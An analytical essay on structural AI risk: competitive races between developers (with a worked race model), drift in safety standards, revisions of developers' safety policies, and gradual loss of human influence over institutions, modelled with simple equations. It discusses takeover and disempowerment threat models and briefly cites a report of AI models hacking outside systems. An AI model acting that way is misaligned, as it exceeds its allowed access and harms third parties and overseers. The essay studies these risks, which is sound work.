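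The evidence for these benefits is modest. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and nobody analysed the same systems with another method to see which hazards that method would miss. None of the systems was a team of agents. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback poorly captures collaboration and social influence. This is a serious limitation for agents that negotiate or copy one another.

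Kroll and colleagues support using STAMP for AI but are unsure how well it will transfer. Engineers can compare ordinary software with a specification, but an AI model learns much of its behaviour from examples. Describing social harms in engineering terms might also leave out what matters most about them. Some safety researchers object that every added control complicates a system and creates new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson's reply that controls can still help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against that model.

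Their most important warning is that people may take passing a STAMP analysis as proof that a system is safe. This is more tempting when the analysis is more detailed, but any analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst chose. Suppose the hospital fixes the reading module, passes its analysis, and tells nurses they no longer need to check potassium results themselves. A year later, the laboratory buys a machine that records off-scale results in a separate column. The program misses these results, and the nurses are no longer checking for them. The analysis helped cause the harm because the hospital relied on it to remove a safeguard that lay outside its boundary.

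Experiments don't remove this danger. Thirty runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of just over 9% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation holds only if the system faces the same conditions in use as in the test.

A safety lead can also become a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which appointing someone to argue against a group's plan had little effect when the others saw the dissent as procedural. They stress that a critic needs independence, information and influence over decisions. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had permission to change any part of the program. A human safety officer whose objections executives can overrule is in a much weaker position, particularly under commercial pressure.

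### When nobody controls the whole

Leveson and Thomas use air traffic control as an example of a controller responsible for a whole system. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many planes might try to land at the same airport at 5 p.m. Each airline's choice could be reasonable, but no single airline can keep all the planes apart.

AI agents can have the same problem even when they want the same thing and have the same accurate information. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. The agents had evidence that A, which had been out of action, was working again. If they all responded by choosing A, three jobs failed and B went unused. If each agent instead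 chose at random, with an 81% chance of picking A, the group would complete 7.3 jobs on average. Completing eight every time would require someone or something to divide the agents between the services.

STPA can describe this situation. The analyst writes down the constraint that requests must not exceed either service's capacity, looks for a controller that could enforce it, and finds none. This result is useful because it explains why improving each agent would not be enough. But in STPA, analysts draw a system's boundary around what its designers can at least partly control. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no designer to receive the recommendation to add a controller.

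The owner of a shared resource can sometimes fill part of the gap. The ordering system blocked checkout without needing authority over the users or their agents, much as the futures exchange paused the market in 2010 without needing authority over traders' programs. But such an owner can enforce rules only for its own service, and it may profit from the activity that causes the harm. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may also lack a team lead.

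Leveson and Thomas count regulation, insurance and the courts as possible controls. An analyst can add them to the diagram, but they work only if the regulator, insurer or court receives feedback in time and has the power to act on it. Within one company, executives can create such a power by committing themselves in advance. Kroll and colleagues describe how large technology companies set a limit on service failures and delay new features once a service exceeds it. Executives can still override the delay, but the companies deliberately make this difficult. No executive can make that commitment for a whole group of competing companies.

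## Competition between AI developers and cuts to safety work

Competition can lead companies to weaken safety controls that each of them would prefer to keep. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

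An investigator looking for an accident would stop at the disabled brake, and one looking for misuse would find that nobody meant harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both approaches focus attention on the last step before a harm, which favours remedies such as better engineering, ethical guidelines and punishment. Those remedies leave in place the incentives that made someone likely to switch off the brake. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. A causal graph can include the incentives as easily as the brake, but the modeller has to start the graph at an earlier point.

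### Incentives that AI changes, and incentives that change AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI and the situations in which people make decisions affect each other. For example, if AI helped one country find another's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, the second country might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. AI would have made the war more likely even if nobody used an AI system to fight it.

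In the other direction, existing rivalries affect how people build and use AI, as they did at Uber. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". The two effects can reinforce each other, because more capable AI makes it more valuable to be first, and the rush to be first produces more capable AI.

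*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant and one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member away. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms does.

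Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety standards as a process of this kind, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. Competitive pressure acts as a control loop similar to those in STAMP, but nobody designed it. Most of Critch's examples are invented stories about the future, so they don't show that the AI industry works this way. But the idea suggests testing for such a process by changing or removing one agent and seeing how much the outcome changes.

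### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

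A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of causing a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

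se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At this point, called a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity e | Capability range µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
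|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Surprisingly, information about capability can make the race in the model more dangerous. Teams that know their own capability take more risks when they are weak. When all teams also know each other's capability, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a close race is very dangerous. The model covers only information about capability, so this isn't an argument against safety audits. Auditors who reported on safety levels could help to enforce an agreement.

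### One careful team, or a rule for all five

In the table's second case, with no information, each of the five teams chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Suppose one team switches to complete safety. It now wins only about one race in 16,000, so the risk is still 80%. If the other four realise they have one fewer serious rival, they raise their safety to 0.25 and the risk falls to 75%, the same as if the careful team had closed down.

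If the other teams don't change, a team that is only somewhat more careful does a little more good, because it still wins sometimes. Its best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.37, which lowers the total risk by 1.3 percentage points.

Without a rule, one team can do very little to reduce the 80% risk of disaster. A rule that holds all five teams to a safety level of 0.8 cuts the risk to 20% and raises each team's chance of winning without a disaster from 4% to 16%. But a team that secretly dropped to 0.5 would win half the races and raise its chance of winning without a disaster to 25%, while the total risk would rise from 20% to 35%.

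Like the pricing programs, the teams respond to one another's strategies, so a full diagram of the race would be a causal game. In this simplified model, there is one race with one winner, all the teams are alike, and precautions always slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective at all. Where that is true, competition could improve safety.

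### Drifting towards an accident

Teams in the race model choose their level of danger deliberately, but real organisations may reach a dangerous level of risk without anybody choosing it. In the 1990s, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation as moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff can't cope with the work if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers try to save money and workers try to save effort, so their everyday adjustments tend to push the organisation towards accidents. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

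Suppose a developer tests its first model for 30 days and tests each later model for 10% less time than the one before. After ten cuts, testing takes about ten days. A manager who compares each model's testing time only with the previous model's will never see a cut of more than three days.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to this kind of drift. "Normalisation of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal when no disaster follows. She developed it by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By the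 night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights, but even 24 flights without a failure can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of nearly 12%.

Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms in AI development: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from the people with authority, and the weakening of independent oversight. Besides Challenger, they draw on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where operators were used to handling faults informally, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

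The comparison with Boeing is the strongest. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI developers likewise mostly write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

The Challenger disaster is a weaker match for AI development because its engineers could measure the damage to a seal, while AI developers have few agreed standards to deviate from. A shorter test might therefore be a lapse or just more efficient. The history of Three Mile Island is itself ambiguous, because most accounts blame the reactor's complexity rather than habits of improvisation.

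All three cases also ended in disaster. If nearly every company in a competitive industry is under pressure to produce, finding that pressure at Boeing doesn't show that such pressure predicts crashes. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these cases how often drift ends in failure. They also accept that the AI field is much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and that "consistency is not proof" of their argument.

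### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same month, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. The old policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops this commitment. It also turns some stricter measures, such as protecting models from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

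Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models, and promised a significant effort to match rivals' better safeguards where the cost is similar. The old commitment to pause was also less firm than many people thought. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

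The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

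When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, however, it gave more reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later requirements would be very hard for one company to meet, and a report by the research organisation RAND had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

### Did competition cause the change?

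Evidence that AI developers compete is easy to find, but it doesn't show that any of them would have kept stricter safety rules without rivals. For example, OpenAI launched a wide range of products on the day of a White House meeting in September 2026 and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Anthropic's own explanation is more direct evidence, but a company has an obvious reason to blame its competitors, since it might otherwise have to admit that a pause would cost too much. However, earlier versions of the policy already made exceptions for rivals' behaviour, so Anthropic did not invent the argument in 2026.

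The but-for test gives different results for different parts of the change. Even without rivals, Anthropic would probably have had to rewrite thresholds that its tests couldn't measure. But competition was probably a but-for cause of dropping the pause, because a company without rivals could have waited until the necessary security was possible. Even then, investors might have objected to a long wait.

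According to the July policy, the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", so the policy also depended on a forecast. On a causal graph, the arrow to the policy should come from what the company expected its rivals to do. That expectation could have had the same effect even if it was false.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a series of policy revisions reflects learning or drifting standards. Changes should follow new safety information if developers are learning, but should follow competitive events and become more permissive if standards are drifting. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, so there is plenty to compare.

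Competitive events are so common that almost any revision will come soon after one. If rivals released 24 important models a year at random times, there would be an 86% chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given revision. Researchers would need to compare the size of competitive events as well as their dates, or find out what executives were discussing at the time.

Anthropic's revision doesn't clearly fit either the race model or drift. It made the policy more permissive about pausing and gave competitors more prominence, but it also added reporting and responded to real problems with the tests. It looks more like a move in the race model than like drift, because Anthropic announced the change and argued for it publicly. The difference matters because a rule that binds every developer would address a race, but drift can happen even without competitors. Drift therefore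 calls for safety staff who can stop a release without the approval of the managers under pressure to ship.

Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first, but they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If several developers did so and cited Anthropic's decision as the reason, that would be better evidence of a race to the bottom than any of Anthropic's statements about itself.

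### Joint commitments

Developers have also made joint promises. In August 2026, a White House meeting with the main AI companies produced a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

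Basu reports that the one-page accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what a collective norm requires: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and political means of punishing anyone who crosses them. The accord makes a start on monitoring. Without penalties, developers have much the same temptation as the cheating team in the numerical example, whether or not they have signed. The accord shows that fierce rivals will sign a common document, but they gave up little by signing. A much better test will come when an auditor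 tells one of them to delay an important product.

### Is every risk structural?

Incentives contribute to almost any risk. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a company is misusing it, for example, but competition may have hurried the model's release. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore treat structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. On this view, it is better to ask how much a particular risk would fall if someone changed the incentives. Asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes no sense, because the perspective applies to every risk.

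Replying to comments on the post, Clarke went further and called the extra abstraction mostly unnecessary. Clarke argued that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to come "mostly" from one of them.

This is a good objection to using "structural" as a label for sorting risks, but not to the argument about remedies. In the race model, one team acting alone can lower the risk by at most 1.3 points if the other four don't change their behavior, while a rule for all five lowers it by 60 points. The difference between these reductions is more informative than the label, and it reflects the point of Google DeepMind's counterfactual definition without requiring a yes-or-no answer.

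### Blame

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger thinks most of the risk AI poses to humanity's survival is structural, like the risk from climate change. He objects that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests malicious intent. Most people don't want to destroy the world, but many will accept some risk to everyone else for a large personal benefit.

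Several commenters disagreed about the terms "accident" and "structural". John Wentworth thought an accident is usually an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island called it an accident and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that does what its developers intended from one that doesn't. Rohin Shah objected that "structural" sounds blameless. Krueger called this "a good point", but worried that talk of blame makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

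Shah's objection matters because there are often identifiable decisions to examine. For example, Uber's engineers switched off a brake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the warnings reached people with authority who chose not to act on them.

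The incentives created by a race between AI developers can explain why recklessness was likely, but the person who was reckless may still deserve the blame. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed the law's distinctions between intending a harm, knowing that it will be a side effect, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. Those distinctions depend on what people knew and intended, not on how much pressure they were under.

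### Adding competition to a risk model

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give no probabilities, and the numbers in the race model come from invented inputs. With five teams and no information, raising µ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 80% to 20%, but nobody has measured µ for the real industry, so the model is not useful for estimating how dangerous the race is. It is useful for working out which changes would help.

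Their argument can still improve a quantitative model, because competitive pressure may cause several safeguards to fail together. Suppose a developer relies on testing, monitoring and outside review to stop a dangerous release. Each fails 10% of the time in quiet periods and 40% of the time when the developer is racing a rival, and the two conditions are equally common. A modeller who used the average failure rate of 25% and assumed the failures were independent would put the chance of all three failing at about 1.6%. If the failures are independent only within each condition, the chance is 3.25%, and nearly all of that comes from periods of racing.

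Including competition in the model also changes which intervention looks best. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would cut the risk to about 1.3%, while keeping the developer out of races would cut it to 0.1%. Using such a model requires estimating how often real safeguards fail under each condition. The developers have most of the relevant records, and the independent auditors that the accord calls for could ask to see them.

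## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

A safety rule for AI developers works only if some institution can enforce it. If regulators, courts and legislatures come to rely on AI, people could lose influence over them even while they keep operating and elections continue. Researchers have described two ways this kind of decline could end in permanent catastrophe. In one, AI weakens society in many small ways until some event causes it to collapse. In the other, the economy, the culture and the state keep functioning, but they no longer depend on people and gradually stop serving them.

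### Small disruptions and a trigger

An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Most writing about AI and existential catastrophe describes a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis instead, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually classify as ethical or social harms. If she is right, treating those harms as separate from existential risk is a mistake.

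Her argument has four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how a system's parts affect one another. The first is a perturbation, such as a fault in one AI model. In the second, propagation, the fault spreads to other systems that depend on the model. In the third, amplification, those systems build on the flawed output and make the errors larger, or the disturbance grows in a feedback loop. In the fourth, transition, a system under slowly rising pressure reaches a critical threshold, or tipping point, and changes abruptly.

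Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack infrastructure, and even democracies watch their citizens constantly.

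Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse during the blackouts, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in this story is too severe to illustrate the hypothesis, which is that a modest disturbance would be enough to bring down a fragile society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a calamity even in a healthy one, so a reader can't tell how much of the collapse came from the years of erosion and how much from the attack. A better illustration would put a sturdy society and a fragile one through the same small crisis and show only the fragile one collapsing.

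An investigator could also name the attack as the proximate cause, but preventing it would leave society just as vulnerable to the next one.

Kasirzadeh's pathway diagram puts more weight on the erosion. Its five hexagons represent clusters of problems: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with loss of trust, economic instability, and infringement of rights. Shapes inside the hexagons stand for the people, communities and institutions that interact with AI, and red diamonds mark the crises the clusters jointly lead to. Her diagram of the decisive scenario instead has one superintelligence whose effects spread outwards. The accumulative diagram shows that fixing one cluster would leave four others. But it doesn't give the strength or speed of the effects, so a government couldn't use it to choose between spending money on the power grid and on restoring public trust.

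One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but most of the economies it disrupted recovered, and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines. Her reply gives a reason why the damage would spread, but the hypothesis also needs a reason why recovery would be impossible.

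The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She replies that taking the interactions seriously shows what to monitor. She recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. These bodies would need to know what level of disruption is dangerous, but she leaves setting thresholds to future work.

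### Disempowerment without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests both because people can control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. As AI takes over more of these roles, both kinds of influence could weaken.

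In the economy, AI replaces workers and then many of the people who make economic decisions, so human earnings and spending matter less. In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and the ideas that spread may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI takes over the work of officials and security forces, and the state can run efficiently with very little democratic participation. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because economic power brings political and cultural influence, and politics and culture affect who holds economic power.

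Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending provide 70% of a government's revenue, and taxes on automated companies provide 10%. A general strike would ruin the government within months, so it has a strong reason to keep workers content. If the two shares were reversed, it could wait for the strike to end. Every worker would still have a vote, but the government would have one less reason to care how they used it.

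Some political scientists see a similar effect in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and need little from taxpayers. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that losing one source of influence need not be decisive if others are strong when the change begins.

In this account, people could lose influence without any disaster, attack, crash or power-seeking AI system, and they might be healthier and richer than before. Backup power and emergency plans might stop Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, since it requires a trigger, but they would not stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Stopping that process would mean keeping institutions dependent on people, or giving people means of control that would work even if institutions no longer depended on them.

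A risk pathway can represent only a small part of the gradual loss of human influence. Chin draws the economic part as a flowchart in which AI displaces human labour, people can't afford basic necessities, and they lose their autonomy. The hazard at the top is generally capable AI, which most people want for its benefits, so Chin expects most of the risk management to happen further down, for instance by making sure that people's needs are met. That is sensible, but it omits the possibility that people's needs are met and they still have no influence over institutions. Chin also defines gradual loss of control as ending in a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, which is Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but the flowchart illustrating this definition contains no such event.

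*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three related categories: prior structural causes, prior AI causes, and harmful feedback loops. All three appear in the perfect storm. Corporate resistance to taxes is a prior structural cause, and a system that produces convincing fakes is a prior AI cause. In the feedback loop, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. As with the flash crash, an acyclic graph can't represent this loop without time steps. Kilian recommends scenario mapping and simulation.

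### A stock and two flows

System dynamics is a way of simulating feedback. The modeller represents a process as stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows that fill or drain them, much like water in a bath. An invented model of disempowerment has one stock, D, which is the share of an institution's decisions that it delegates to AI. It changes at the rate

rD(1 − D) − bD,

where r is the pull of delegation and b is public resistance.

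The inflow, rD(1 − D), contains a reinforcing loop. Delegation spreads faster once it is common, because departments copy one another, but it slows as fewer decisions remain to hand over. The outflow, bD, is a balancing loop in which people take back a fraction b of the delegated decisions each year. Epidemiologists use the same equation for an infection that people can catch again after they recover.

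D stops changing when the flows are equal, which happens at D = 1 − b/r if b is less than r, and at zero otherwise. In the table, r is 0.4 a year and the institution starts by delegating 5% of its decisions.

| Resistance b | Share delegated after 10 years | After 20 years | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 72% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 4% | 0% |

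The last three rows have the same arrows, with delegation leading to more delegation and also to resistance that reduces it. A diagram of those arrows alone wouldn't show whether the institution would end up delegating three-quarters of its decisions or none. The equation also shows when an intervention would be effective. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the eventual share of delegated decisions by two-thirds, but raising it by only another 0.1 brings the share to zero.

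Nobody has measured r or b for any government, so these numbers are not forecasts. Data from the first few years of delegation would be a poor guide to r, b or the eventual share, because while D is small it grows at a rate of roughly r − b a year, and different pairs of values can give the same rate. Growth of about 30% a year fits an r of 0.3 with no resistance, which would lead to an eventual share of 100%. It also fits an r of 0.4 with resistance of 0.1 (75%) and an r of 0.9 with resistance of 0.6 (33%).

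D is also a crude measure. It weights a parking permit the same as a declaration of war, and it might not count any delegation when a minister signs whatever an AI system drafts. A more serious model would need separate stocks for different kinds of decision, and for the skills and legal powers people need to take decisions back from AI systems.

### Where is the resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues because societies in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback taking "exclusively the form of positive feedback". In the model's terms, both scenarios leave out b, so the outcome in the table's first row follows almost automatically.

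Jedlička can point to many historical precedents. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. People may also resist a system because they feel it is taking away their freedom to choose, whatever it does to their incomes. Others will defend AI because their jobs or closest relationships depend on it, and the two camps could come into open conflict.

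Countries may also diverge. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security could soften the shock of job losses, while the Chinese state's control over its economy and media gives it different ways to manage AI. A single r and b for the world would hide these differences. An average of 37.5% delegation, for instance, could mean that every country is at that level, or that half have reached 75% and the rest have rejected AI. Only in the second case could a country that changed its mind copy others that had chosen differently.

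The criticism fairly describes where both scenarios end up, but "exclusively" goes too far. Kasirzadeh's chart of accumulating risk has a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries, and she writes about a point at which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and the possibility of using one part of society to check another, such as the state to restrain companies. They expect these defences to weaken, partly because a government with automated security forces would have less to fear from protesters. Their position is better described as a claim that b falls as D rises.

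That claim gives the model a tipping point. Suppose r is still 0.4 but resistance equals 0.5(1 − D)², so that it is strongest when people make all the decisions and vanishes when they make none. At 10% delegation, resistance is about 0.41, and people take back decisions slightly faster than institutions hand them over. At 30%, resistance is about 0.25, and institutions hand over decisions faster than people take them back. The tipping point is at 20%. An institution that has delegated 15% of its decisions will drift back to zero, while one that has delegated 25% will drift to 100%.

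This version can represent a decline with or without a trigger. If an institution at 15% hands over another tenth of its decisions during an emergency, it passes the 20% tipping point, and the change continues after the emergency ends. If better AI instead raises r from 0.4 to 0.45, the tipping point drops to 10%, and an institution still at 15% is past it without any emergency.

Waiting makes the change harder to undo. At 60% delegation, r would have to fall below 0.2 before people began to regain control, and at 90% it would have to fall below 0.05. Someone who assumed a constant b would expect the same policy to work equally well in any year.

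The disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit's group is largely about whether resistance gets stronger or weaker as people lose influence, and examples of resistance alone won't settle it. The Luddites show that people fight back, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI, but they won by withholding their work, which is a threat only while studios need writers. Their strike supports both Jedlička's view that resistance can succeed and the view of Kulveit and colleagues that it depends on people being needed.

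### Forecasts that change the outcome

Jedlička adds a factor missing from both versions of the model: people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money, and a prediction of AI takeover could turn out false because it leads people to prevent the takeover. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of a technological breakthrough disrupts society enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the breakthrough happens.

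A small change to the original model shows how much this could matter. The value of r stays at 0.4, but resistance becomes 0.1 + 0.4F, where F is the eventual level of delegation that experts forecast and the public believes. If the experts forecast 75%, resistance rises to 0.4 and delegation falls to zero. If they forecast zero, resistance stays at 0.1 and delegation reaches 75%. The only forecast that comes true is 37.5%. An expert who predicted 75% would seem badly wrong afterwards, even though the prediction might have prevented that outcome.

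Expectations can also make a loss of human influence more likely. If people think AI control is inevitable, they may not resist it, and companies may invest more to avoid being left behind. Jedlička also allows that governments might suppress unrest and come out stronger, and that some paths could still lead to the kind of disempowerment the gradual scenarios describe. A country might follow one of those scenarios for years before a revolt interrupted it.

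That caution is reasonable, but it makes the alternative hard to test, since peace, revolt and failed revolt would all be consistent with it. Jedlička concedes that the paper doesn't turn its social mechanisms into a systematic way of building scenarios. But the paper offers a better list of the variables a serious model should include than either of the two accounts Jedlička criticises.

### Attempts at a formal model

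Several researchers have tried to model the process mathematically. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) focuses on governments that attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. These governments come to treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and hand more decisions to AI. Experts in long-term planning leave or are reassigned to emergencies, and eventually the government lacks the people it needs to question the AI's advice.

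Sahoo's main equation gives next year's human capacity to challenge AI decisions:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − α).

D is again the share of decisions delegated, δ is the loss of capacity from delegation, and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only in years when people don't use that capacity. With δ at 8% and α at 9%, the decline becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years at slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 at faster ones. Sahoo finds that formal ways to challenge AI decisions only delay this point, and that protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it further. Only a larger package of measures, which also requires human deliberation on some decisions, allows capacity to recover.

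An irreversible threshold appears in every scenario because Sahoo's equation lets capacity fall or stay level but never rise, not because the result is robust, as Sahoo suggests. If AI makes every decision and nobody uses their own judgement, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, to about 6% after 15 years. Adding a training programme that restores 5% of the missing capacity each year would make it level off at about 23%. Whether 23% is enough to recover from is an empirical question, but the original equation rules out any levelling off in advance. Jedlička's complaint about missing balancing loops applies more strongly to this model than to either of the scenarios.

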